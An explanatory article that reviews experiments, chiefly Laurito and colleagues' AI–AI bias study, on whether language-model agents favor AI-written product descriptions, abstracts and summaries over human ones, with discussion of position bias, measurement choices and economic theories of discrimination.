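# Do AI agents favor AI-written offers and AI counterparts over human ones?

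## What favoring an AI over a person means

An AI agent is software that searches, compares, bargains, books and pays on behalf of a person or firm. Some of the offers it chooses between come from people, and others now come from AI. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments to test whether agents favor the AI's offer when a person's is just as good. The worry is that people and businesses without AI could lose sales or jobs as a result, or no longer be considered at all.

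Agents run on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write and judge text. A chatbot built on such a model mostly produces replies. An agent can also break a goal into steps, fetch information from other services and carry out actions such as payments, according to *Agentic AI and consumers*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2026). When that report was published in March 2026, consumer shopping agents could search, compare and start simple actions, usually with the user's confirmation. In September Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse, an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Meta also promotes it for selling a car or lowering a bill, as Revell (2026)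 reports in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, so the same product can act for a buyer or a seller. Firms use agents to answer customers, process refunds, recommend products and manage marketing campaigns, according to the authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Employers also use language models to sort résumés.

Most shoppers still complete purchases themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. But purchases by agents are growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, reports that agent orders from November 26 to 30 were 197 times their level in the 2025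 peak season. Forter sells fraud prevention to online stores and counts only orders on its own network, and the total could still be small if the 2025 level was tiny.

### Four sellers of one repair

Suppose someone tells an agent to book a washing machine repair. Four sellers offer the same repair at the same price, with equally good technicians.

| Seller | Who writes the advert | Who answers the buyer |
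|---|---|---|
| The unaided repairer | The repairer | The repairer |
| The assisted repairer | A language model, at the repairer's request | The repairer |
| The firm with an agent | A language model | The firm's agent, on behalf of its staff |
| The AI seller | The AI seller | The AI seller, with no person in the loop |

The AI seller still has to hire a human technician to do the physical work on each job, but no person writes its offers, sets its terms or reads its messages.

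The owner's agent could keep booking the AI seller for any of four reasons, and each would divide the sellers differently. The agent may prefer machine-written prose, in which case the unaided repairer loses to the other three. The cleanest test compares the unaided repairer with the assisted one, because a person runs both businesses and only the wording differs. This problem is also the cheapest to fix, since the unaided repairer can have a model rewrite the advert. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, call the cost of doing so a gate tax, because the repairer pays it only to get past AI choosers.

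Self-preference is the narrower case in which a model favors text that it wrote itself. Suppose the owner's agent runs on Claude, the assisted repairer used ChatGPT and the firm used Claude. Self-preference then helps the firm but not the assisted repairer. If an experiment compares human prose only with the chooser's own prose, its results could reflect either self-preference or a general preference for machine prose. Separating the two requires a third advert, written by a different model.

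The agent may also treat the AI seller differently from the three businesses that people run, whatever its offer's wording, because the seller discloses that it is an AI or a marketplace labels it as one. To isolate this effect, a researcher keeps the text fixed and changes only the statement of who wrote it or who stands behind it. Any resulting change in judgment is attribution bias, whether the statement is true or false. This bias can be for or against AI.

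Access rules can exclude sellers before an agent compares them. Some agents find sellers, exchange messages or pay through an agent protocol, a shared technical standard for such dealings. If the owner's agent looks for repairers only through a protocol that requires software on the seller's side, it finds the firm with an agent and the AI seller but misses the assisted and unaided repairers, however well their adverts read. There is no bias to measure in this case, because the agent never compared the four.

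One booking, or even ten, can't show which cause is at work, if any, because agents also make mistakes. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents misread what the shopper wanted, and others did not know what to ask. Such agents will sometimes pass over the better seller for reasons unrelated to any preference for AI, so the experiments need many trials and a comparison that changes one thing at a time.

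### Three kinds of discrimination

Economists faced the same mix of possible causes when they studied employers, landlords and car dealers. *Field Experiments on Discrimination* (Bertrand and Duflo, 2016) defines discrimination as treating members of a minority group less favorably than otherwise identical members of the majority in similar circumstances. This definition does not specify why they are treated differently. Economists have two standard explanations, and psychologists have suggested a third.

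Gary Becker's 1957 theory attributes discrimination to taste, meaning that some employers dislike hiring members of a group and give up money to avoid it. In the repair example, a buyer with such a taste treats a human seller's price p as p + d, where d is the amount the buyer would pay to avoid dealing with a person. If d is 15 dollars, the buyer chooses a 90-dollar repair from the AI seller over an equal one at 80 dollars from a person, and is 10 dollars worse off. In Becker's theory, perfect competition corrects this, because employers without the dislike earn more and drive out those who have it. The correction is weaker when an agent does the buying, because the owner of the washing machine pays for the skewed choice and may never see the cheaper offer.

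Phelps and Arrow, in the early 1970s, explained unequal treatment without any dislike. In their account the chooser has imperfect information about the individual and fills the gap with what is known about the group. A simple form of the idea is:

estimated quality = w × (quality the advert suggests) + (1 − w) × (average quality of the seller's group)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an advert reveals. Suppose two adverts both suggest a quality of 8 out of 10, and w is one half. If sellers with AI-written adverts average 7 and sellers who write their own average 6, the estimates are 7.5 and 7, so the agent books the seller with the AI-written advert even though the two adverts are equally good evidence. If adverts reveal nothing, w is 0 and each seller's estimate is the group average. If the owner then requires at least 6.5, the agent rejects every seller who writes without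 help, including the excellent ones. Bertrand and Duflo describe the same extreme for employers who learn nothing useful from individual applications.

Statistical discrimination is efficient in theory if the averages it relies on are accurate, and Bertrand and Duflo expect that many economists would allow it for that reason. They also warn that any kind of discrimination can be self-fulfilling. If unaided repairers expect rejection and stop investing in their work, the average quality of that work falls until it matches the stereotype.

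The third kind is implicit discrimination. Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan argued that people sometimes discriminate without intending to or being aware of it, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *Think You're Not Racist?*. Bertrand and Duflo write that implicit bias shapes behavior most when a situation is ambiguous, time is short or attention is elsewhere, as is often true for a recruiter with a pile of résumés. In *Implicit discrimination in hiring*, Rooth (2007) looked for implicit bias in real hiring decisions. He compared callbacks for applicants with Arab- or Muslim-sounding names and applicants with Swedish-sounding names, then measured the explicit and implicit attitudes of a sample of the recruiters who had made the decisions.

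The concept of implicit discrimination can be applied to a language model without settling whether the model is aware of anything. A model discriminates implicitly when its choices follow the markers of a group although neither its instructions nor its stated reasons mention the group. Machine-sounding prose is such a marker, and Laurito and colleagues rely on it alone, without testing whether their models recognized AI authorship. Their definition of discrimination is narrower than the economists'. It covers a bare preference for AI and a mistaken inference about quality from AI prose, but not an accurate inference, which economists would still class as statistical discrimination.

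### The correspondence experiment

Data on ordinary hiring cannot show whether a group marker affected the decision or something correlated with the marker did. The employer saw things about each applicant that the researcher did not, and any of them could explain a gap. Audit studies address this problem by sending out matched pairs of real people. In one example described by Bertrand and Duflo, Ayres and Siegelman had 38 trained testers use the same script to bargain for 306 cars at 153 dealerships in the Chicago area. Dealers quoted white men lower prices than they quoted white women or Black buyers of either sex. The method is imperfect because no two people match in every respect and the testers know what the study is about.

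A correspondence experiment uses fictitious written applications instead of real applicants. The researcher gives the applications equal qualifications, assigns the identity marker at random, sends them in response to real advertisements and counts the replies. Because the marker is random, a gap in replies larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the marker.

Carlsson and Rooth (2007), in *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data*, sent invented applications to job openings in Sweden. The applicants were 25 to 30 years old and had two to four years of experience in the occupation. Some had first names such as Erik or Lars, and others had names such as Ali or Mohammed. The applications with Swedish names brought 50% more callbacks for interviews.

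Researchers report such results in several ways that are easy to confuse. Carlsson and Rooth's 2006 working paper counts an opening as a usable test if the employer invites at least one of the two applicants. It defines net discrimination as the number of openings where only the majority applicant is invited, minus the number where only the minority applicant is, divided by the number of usable tests. Take an invented case with 100 usable tests, where Erik is the majority applicant and Ali the minority applicant. Employers invite both in 45 tests, only Erik in 40 and only Ali in 15. Net discrimination is 25%. Erik gets 85 invitations and Ali gets 60, so Erik gets 42% more. Among the 55 employers who invited only one of them, 40 chose Erik, or 73%. Experiments on language models usually report a figure of this last type, called the preference rate, which is the share of valid choices that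 go to the AI-written option. A rate of 50% means no preference. Because a model that has to pick one of two adverts cannot choose both, a preference rate will tend to look larger than a callback gap.

With this method, it is much easier to show that a marker matters than to show why. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. They also varied the quality of the résumés. Better ones raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white-sounding names and by less for Black-sounding ones. If employers had been using race to fill in missing information, which is called statistical discrimination, better information should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers stopped reading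 at the name. Bertrand and Duflo report that Kaas and Manger got the opposite result in Germany. Applicants with German names received 1.29 times as many callbacks as those with Turkish names, but the gap disappeared once the application included a reference letter, which fits statistical discrimination well. Bertrand and Duflo conclude that, with a few exceptions, field experiments have struggled to link the patterns they find to a particular theory.

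Laurito and colleagues modeled their test of language models on Carlsson and Rooth's experiment, but changing who wrote a text can also change its quality. Replacing Erik with Ali changes an applicant's name but not the qualifications, whereas replacing a human-written advert with a machine-written one changes every sentence and may improve some of them. A model might then prefer the new advert because it is better, so studies that compare prose need some outside check on the quality of each text.

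### Preference, advantage and exclusion

Laboratory experiments can test whether agents prefer AI-written offers and AI counterparts to human ones. Whether that preference leaves people worse off is a separate question, because even widespread discrimination may explain only a small part of a group's disadvantage. In their Swedish study, Carlsson and Rooth estimate that one in four employers discriminated against men with Arabic-sounding names, but in their simulations ethnic discrimination accounts for less than one sixth of the unemployment gap between natives and immigrants.

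The advantage a seller gains from agents' preference for AI-written adverts depends on how many decisions agents make. Suppose two equally good repairers would otherwise split the market evenly, and only one has an AI-written advert. If agents decided 1% of bookings and always chose that advert, its seller's share would rise only from 50% to 50.5%. If agents decided 80% of bookings and chose it just 60% of the time, the share would reach 58%. A mild preference in a market full of agents therefore has more effect than an extreme one in today's shops, where the traffic figures that Wahba reports are closer to the 1% example. The advantage can also disappear while the preference remains, if the other repairer pays for a model to rewrite its advert. That repairer's remaining disadvantage is the cost of the model, the gate tax.

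Exclusion means that a seller cannot get the business at any price or quality. A strong enough preference could produce it, as when an agent judges sellers only by group averages, but so can a rule that involves no preference. According to Forter, ChatGPT and Google's agent check out through commerce protocols and can buy only from stores that support the protocol they use. Protocol checkouts made up 20% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of November 23. The agents behind the other 80%, including Muse, browsed the stores' own pages and filled in forms as a shopper would. A store without a protocol could have received any of those orders but none of the protocol orders, whether a person or an AI wrote its product descriptions.

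## Experiments on AI-written and human-written offers

Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two offers of the same thing, one written by a person and the other by a model. They released a preprint in July 2024, and PNAS published a revised version in July 2025. In five of the six published comparisons, the models chose the AI-written offer more often than human judges did, by 11 to 53 percentage points.

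### How the experiment worked

The offers were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human-written versions were the shop's product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models wrote competing versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

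For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a list of features without the sales talk, because a model that reads the seller's text may copy its style. For an electric kettle, the list might give the capacity, the material and the automatic shut-off. Each of the five models then wrote a new description from the product's title and this list. The human and AI descriptions therefore rest on roughly the same facts, but every AI version lacks anything GPT-4 left off the list.

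For the papers, each model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. These were two to three times as long as the originals, which would have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers added a target length to the prompt. The lengths then roughly matched.

For the films, the models received only the title and year, so they wrote the plot summaries from what they had learned in training. This is the least controlled of the three comparisons, because the two summaries may mention different events and a model could choose one for its story rather than its prose.

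The same five models then chose between the offers, giving 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each type of offer and 75 in all. The prompts imitated requests to an assistant. For products, in the preprint, Laurito and colleagues told the model that its client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one, even if the two were practically identical. For papers, the model had to decide which of two belonged in a literature review, and for films, which one to recommend buying. The prompts asked about the product, the research or the film, not the writing, so a model that consistently chooses one style of prose is treating the style as evidence about the item.

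Each choice took two queries. In the first, the model answered in ordinary text. The second included that answer and asked for the number of the chosen option in a fixed format, or an empty value if the answer made no clear choice. The researchers counted empty values as invalid and left them out of the preference rate. They accepted up to about 30% invalid answers and rewrote the prompt when the share passed about half. They showed every pair twice, with the order swapped.

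Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt all 75 combinations from the item-by-item counts in the study's public code repository, and all matched the published values. He found that only 93 of the 100 papers appear in the runs. He also counted 21,828 valid answers and 1,280 invalid ones (about 5.5% of the total). The invalid answers were unevenly spread. When GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries, it gave no valid answer in 108 to 142 of every 500 trials.

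Leaving out invalid answers can change the result. The repository holds three runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between GPT-4's film summaries and the human ones. It preferred the AI text 54% of the time in the run with 22 invalid answers, 66% in the run with 94, and 70%, the published figure, in the run with 142. If all 142 invalid answers had gone to the human summaries, the published rate would have been 50%. This is the worst case, as Żatuchin's other film runs vary much less.

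### The models against the human judges

To check whether the AI texts were simply better, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants, six for each type of offer, to choose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written what. The assistants could also express no preference. The AI texts they judged came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers then defined AI–AI bias as the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds the assistants' preference.

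| Writer of the AI text | Offer | Models choosing the AI text | Human judges choosing it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The product results stand out because human judges usually preferred the seller's own description, while the models usually preferred the AI-written one. Both groups favored GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, but the models favored them more strongly. Models chose GPT-3.5's film summaries 56% of the time, a mild preference, but people liked them just as much, so this isn't bias under the study's definition.

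The models' rates in the table are averages over the choosing models. Żatuchin reports that GPT-4's product descriptions won between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on which model chose, and GPT-3.5's won between 55% and 76%. Every choosing model favored the AI-written product descriptions, and did so more often when GPT-4 had written them.

The human rates are much less certain. If one of the six product judges had chosen AI text 80% of the time instead of the average 36%, the human rate for products would have risen by about 7 points. That is small beside the 53-point product gap, but a shift of the same size would remove more than half of the 12-point film gap.

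The human rates, meaning how often people chose the AI text, also depend on how "no preference" answers are counted. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the preprint lists 59 choices for the AI text, 138 for the human text and 17 answers of "no preference". Laurito and colleagues divided 59 by all 214 answers and got 28%, although they had dropped the models' invalid answers. Excluding the "no preference" answers too gives 30%. The difference is larger for papers, where the human rate rises from 60% to 65% for GPT-4's abstracts and from 46% to 53% for GPT-3.5's. The published human rates differ somewhat from the preprint's, so this correction does not carry over exactly, but if the published version counts the same way, much of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts comes from the counting. The product gaps would remain under any reasonable way of counting.

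Yu (2025), in a letter to the journal titled *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that the models' preference could partly reflect polish, since amateur or crowdsourced human text may be less polished even when it contains the same facts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put substantial effort into their abstracts. They also said they used human judges because the AI writing might be better, though whether human taste is the right standard remains open to dispute. They agreed that the next study needs a larger and more varied panel.

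### First-item bias

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Laurito and colleagues measured this on pairs that included GPT-4's texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first of two product descriptions 73% of the time. With film summaries, GPT-4 chose the first 73% of the time, Mixtral 8x22B 70%, and Llama 68%. The other rates of choosing the first option were between 46% and 59%, except that Qwen2.5 72B chose the second of two abstracts 60% of the time.

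A habit of choosing the first option can hide a strong preference for AI-written text. In an example from the study, a model takes the first option out of habit in 80% of trials. In the other 20%, its choice depends on the texts, and it picks the AI-written one nine times out of ten. If each text comes first equally often, the researchers will see the model choose the AI-written text in only 58% of all trials.

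- When the AI text comes first, it wins all of the habitual choices and 90% of the rest: 80% + 18% = 98%.
- When the AI text comes second, it wins only 90% of the attentive choices: 18%.

The average over both orders is 58%, which looks like a mild preference. In general, if s is the share of choices made by habit and p is the preference rate in the others, then:

observed rate = s × 50% + (1 − s) × p

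Without swapping the order, the researchers could have reported 98% or 18%, depending on which text they put first. Swapping splits the habitual choices evenly between the two texts, but those choices still count in the total and pull the observed rate toward 50%. Running more swapped trials doesn't correct this, because the share of habitual choices stays the same.

One remedy for position bias is to exclude pairs where the model picked the same position in both orders. Żatuchin did this for the 27 runs with the necessary records. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Excluding those items changed a run's preference rate by 14.5 percentage points on average and by at most 42. The position bias also varied between runs. GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice on one day and chose the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

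The model's true preference could be as high as the 90% in the example, but Laurito and colleagues don't claim that it is. The calculation assumes that the model would have liked the AI text just as much in the trials that habit decided. Perhaps habit takes over when the two texts seem equally good. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from a study of summaries, in which position mattered more when the AI summary shared more of its wording with the human one. If so, 58% is closer to the model's preference across all the offers, and 90% describes only the pairs with a clear difference.

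A listing's position can matter more to a seller than its wording. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) presented five models with pairs of listings for software tools that an agent could call. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share of selections was about 72 points higher, a split of roughly 86 to 14. Claude was the exception and favored the second listing. Position bias is therefore not confined to the older models that Laurito and colleagues tested.

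### From the preprint to the published version

The preprint covered only products and papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the AI texts, and eight models chose between them, including small ones such as Qwen1.5 4B and Llama 3 8B. The published version added films, dropped the small models and replaced the larger Llama and Qwen models with newer releases. The downloadable models also wrote texts in this version, so each of the five models was tested on texts from all five.

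Sales talk explains little of the preference for AI-written product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues found. They tried two prompts for writing the descriptions. The first asked for an advert that would attract buyers. The results seemed overstated next to the human descriptions, so the second asked for a plain listing and withheld the product's title. The plain listings should have done much worse if sales talk were the main cause, but GPT-4 preferred its own adverts 88% of the time and its own plain listings 87% of the time. The largest drop was for Llama 3 70B, from 89% to 79%. Sales talk does influence models, since all five in *Advertising to Agents* favored promotional copy over a neutral description.

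The smallest model in the preprint's results, Qwen1.5 4B, showed almost no preference. It chose AI-written products 52% to 56% of the time and AI-written abstracts 50% to 52%. Small models may not detect the difference in style, or a tendency to pick by position may have hidden a preference, since this model took the first product in 68% of trials. The researchers had excluded four other models that gave mostly invalid answers or, in one case, picked the first option 89% of the time.

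The conclusions changed too. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues reported discrimination for products but called the paper experiment inconclusive, because the human judges also liked GPT-4's abstracts. In the published version, they count any excess over the human judges' rate as bias, so the paper experiment now supports the claim. The numbers for GPT-4's abstracts barely changed, but the question changed from whether people share the preference to whether they share it to the same degree. The second question is reasonable, but its answer depends heavily on the exact human rate, which is the weakest measurement in the study.

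Laurito and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides the small panel. They used one selection prompt per task, so a differently worded request might produce a different rate. They never told the models who wrote a text. They also could not determine whether the models disfavor human prose in general or only prose with traces of a particular class, race or nationality, which are more common in human writing than in AI writing.

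### Newer models and other kinds of text

All five models in the published study date from 2024 or earlier, and agents now run on much stronger ones. No one appears to have published a rerun of the three original experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, or in another language. Żatuchin checked the original calculations but did not replicate the experiments. He also discloses a commercial interest, since he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Other researchers have compared AI and human text in different fields, some with newer models.

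The study of summaries by Fang and colleagues is the closest in design. They tested nine models, including Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3, all small by current standards at 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Each model read an article from a news or how-to collection and two summaries of it, one by a person and one by a model, and picked the better one. To control for length, the researchers used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model picked the same summary both times, which is the remedy for first-item bias described above.

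Across more than 94,000 judgments, the models rarely chose the human summary. In every model except the smallest, the preference for AI summaries was strongest when the two summaries shared few words and phrases. Most of the preference disappeared when they overlapped heavily. The models preferred AI summaries even when a model with only 1 billion parameters wrote them, which makes superior quality a less likely explanation. Fang and colleagues had no human judges, so their study establishes a preference for AI text but not a bias in the sense that Laurito and colleagues use.

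Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whole papers instead of abstracts in *LLM-REVal*. They collected 100 human-written submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write competing papers on the same topics. An AI reviewer then scored all of them. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper in 26%, with the rest tied. With an average score of 6 as the threshold, the reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favored the AI papers when they did the reviewing.

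Human annotators instead preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. But they saw only 15 pairs, and Li and colleagues had picked the pairs where the AI reviewer's scores differed most. That selection makes disagreement more likely, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The papers in a pair also differed in more than style, because the system that wrote the AI papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, to save time and computing costs.

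A smaller test in the same study better isolates the effect of wording. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, almost to the acceptance threshold. This effect is much smaller than the win rates suggest.

Results for fiction are mixed. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers and an AI judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing the source. The readers rated the AI stories higher on authenticity and elaboration, with no significant difference on the other nine qualities, while the AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11. For novelty, the judge gave the AI stories an average of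 4.90 out of 5 and the human stories 4.20, while the readers gave them 3.18 and 3.03. For creativity, the judge's averages differed by only a tenth of a point because it gave nearly every story full marks.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) did not find this preference in a test of literary style. AI models had to choose between a passage by a person and a passage by an AI. When they did not know which was which, they chose the AI passage 49.5% of the time in the first round and 49.7% in the second. These averages could come from models with opposite preferences, but they do not fit a general rule that models prefer AI-written prose.

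The largest real-world dataset also suggests that AI does not favor AI-written text as a rule. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They classed a text as AI-assisted if they estimated, from word frequencies, that a language model had written more than 15% of it. At ICLR, an AI-assisted review scored a human-written paper 0.25 points higher than a human review did, and an AI-assisted paper 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like AI–AI bias.

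The apparent preference of AI-assisted reviews for AI-assisted papers disappeared once Sharma and colleagues took the quality of the papers into account. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers, whoever had written them, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. If such reviews added 0.8 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, a group in which three quarters of the papers were weak would gain 0.6 points on average, and a group in which one quarter were weak would gain 0.2, even if no reviewer favored AI text. The reviewers were people who used a language model for some of their writing, and each scored papers one at a time. The finding suggests that preference rates from experiments in which a model alone chooses between two texts may not carry over to decisions in which a person still has a say, but it does not contradict those experiments.

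## Bias or better judgment

A model that picks the AI-written advert may be making a mistake, or it may have noticed something that people miss. Laurito and colleagues conclude that bias is the likelier explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The two offers have the same content.
2. The model still prefers the AI-written one.
3. The style of an offer is no evidence about the thing on offer.
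4. The preference is therefore an error. Either the model wrongly treats machine prose as a sign of quality, or it has a liking for machine prose that has nothing to do with its task.

The preference rates show that the models favor AI-written offers. The rest of the argument is open to challenge, and Laurito and colleagues present their claim about style only as a presumption that evidence could overturn.

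### Is the content the same?

The assumption that the human and AI versions have equal content is safest for product descriptions, because the models worked from the seller's own facts and had little chance to add true ones the seller had left out. A model writing an abstract could report different results from those the paper's authors chose, and two summaries of a film could differ even more. Products are also where the gap between models' and people's preferences is widest.

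Machine writing may carry less information than human writing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine texts in nine languages, including news stories, student essays and answers to questions. The human texts had more exact numbers, names, places and dates, while the machine texts tended to make general statements with little supporting detail. Explaining these differences in the prompt closed the gap fully or partly in more than half of the cases. If adverts follow the same pattern, a model that prefers the AI version is choosing the less informative listing, which makes its preference harder to defend.

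### Can style be evidence?

Researchers usually write their own abstracts, so an unclear abstract is some evidence of a weak paper. Suppose half of all papers are good, and 60% of the good ones but only 30% of the weak ones have clear abstracts. Then two thirds of the papers with clear abstracts are good, and a reader who knows nothing else about the papers should choose those. This rule fails in the experiment because the models wrote new abstracts for good and weak papers alike. But nobody told the choosing models this, so following the rule would not have been foolish, since it works on ordinary papers.

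The rule will also stop working outside the laboratory if most researchers have a model write their abstracts. If good and weak papers are equally common and 95% of each have clear abstracts, only half of the papers with clear abstracts are good. Machine prose could become a sign of a weak paper, since Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted conference papers were more often weak.

An advert is poorer evidence. Whoever writes a kettle's listing rarely helped make the kettle, so good wording is little reason to expect the kettle to last. The same goes for films, because the Wikipedia contributors who summarize a plot did not make the film. A repairer's own advert falls in between, because a person who writes carelessly might also work carelessly.

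### Who bears the cost?

Both listings in a pair described the same product, so a real buyer would have lost nothing by choosing either one. The model's preference would have harmed the seller it passed over, much as an employer who always invites Erik over an equally qualified Ali harms Ali and not the firm.

The buyer loses only when wording outweighs a real difference, such as a lower price. The most an agent would overpay for the AI-written listing is the amount d in Becker's theory, and tests that pair identical products cannot measure it. A model that chooses the AI-written listing 89% of the time when the products are identical might switch to the human-written one for a discount of 50 cents, or only for a discount of 30 dollars.

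### Three measures of one preference

Researchers have scored such choices in three ways, which can give different results for the same choices. In an invented test, an agent running on Claude chooses between a repairer's own advert and one that Claude wrote. The agent picks Claude's advert 70% of the time, and human judges pick it 60% of the time. When the researchers replace Claude's advert with an equally good one by ChatGPT, the agent picks that over the repairer's 72% of the time.

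| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw preference rate | Share of choices for Claude's advert | 70%, which is 20 points above no preference |
| Excess over human judges | 70% − 60% | 10 points |
| Excess over an equally good text by another model | 70% − 72% | −2 points |

The last row rules out self-preference but not a general preference for machine prose, because ChatGPT's advert is also machine-written and any such preference cancels out in the subtraction. The repairer who writes without help still loses at least 70% of the time.

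Published results show the same kind of disagreement. The models tested by Laurito and colleagues chose GPT-4's film summaries over human-written ones 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5's product descriptions 66% of the time. Measured against the human judges, though, the bias was larger for the product descriptions (37 points) than for the film summaries (12 points).

### The "better shopper" objection

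Subtracting the human rate makes sense only if people are a good standard. Laurito and colleagues treat their human judges' preferences as a plausible upper limit on the real information in machine prose, because people should also notice whatever the style reveals about a product. A defender of the models could reply that a model reads every line of a listing, doesn't tire after many comparisons, and may know better than a research assistant which product features matter. On this view, the 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions shows how much people miss.

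The objection is weaker for this experiment than it first seems, because the two products were identical and even a skilled shopper could not find a better one. At most, a skilled shopper could pick the listing that gave more reason for confidence, and the AI version contained only the seller's own facts. Some of the models also showed first-item bias, a tendency to favor whichever option came first, which a good shopper would not have.

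The objection has more force for abstracts and for stronger models. A model that has read a great deal of research may well notice things in an abstract that a research assistant outside the field would miss. Outcomes can settle this, but a larger panel of people can't, because it would still only show what people prefer. If the products that models choose break less often than the ones people choose, or the papers they choose hold up better, then the models are better judges and their disagreement with people is not a flaw.

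People may also be too easily impressed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 participants in five experiments answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who had the advice almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as participants without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but they still declined far less often than participants without AI.

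The experiments show people accepting fluent text that is wrong, though advice on hard questions differs from a shop listing. If fluency also swayed the human judges of product descriptions or abstracts, the rate at which they chose AI text already contains some of the error, and subtracting it makes the models look less biased than they are. If the judges instead disliked prose that sounded like a machine, subtracting their rate makes the models look more biased than they are. Laurito and colleagues wanted the comparison partly to separate AI–AI bias from a general appeal of AI prose to everyone, and it does that, but it cannot show whether the human judges were right.

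### What people prefer when they don't know the author

Whether people in general like AI text depends on the kind of text and on the reader. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed participants popular questions, each with an answer by a person or by an AI, and told only half of the participants where the answers came from. Participants tended to prefer the AI answers, but much less so when they knew the source.

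Wang and colleagues asked 19 annotators, all researchers or practitioners who work with language models, to judge texts in their native languages. The annotators favored human and machine text about equally often overall, but leaned strongly toward the machine text when they could not tell which was which. They identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time on average, with near-perfect scores on Chinese answers to questions and scores no better than chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese encyclopedia text.

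A test may not be blind even if nobody names the author. Some of the judges whom Laurito and colleagues hired may have recognized GPT-4's style and marked it down. Their low rate of choosing its product descriptions could partly reflect a dislike of AI text rather than of the product. Nobody asked the judges to guess the author, so the size of this effect is unknown. They probably had less practice at spotting AI text than the experts whom Wang and colleagues recruited.

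The largest recent experiments on fiction are in *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In the first, 1,498 adults each read a story by a person or by ChatGPT. They rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. Half of the readers were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the truth, so this was not a blind test either. Readers also gave higher ratings when they believed that the author was human. In two further experiments, 905 adults read both kinds of story and guessed the origin no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

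According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the published version of the first experiment had 1,682 readers but only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Adding readers would not show whether ChatGPT writes better stories in general or the three human stories happened to be weak. Tutone and colleagues, who used far more stories, found little difference in readers' ratings. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, notes that much of the speculation about the Villanova result rests on the idea that many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to nuance. If they do, the ratings measure ease of reading, and whether that counts as quality depends on what a reader wants from a story.

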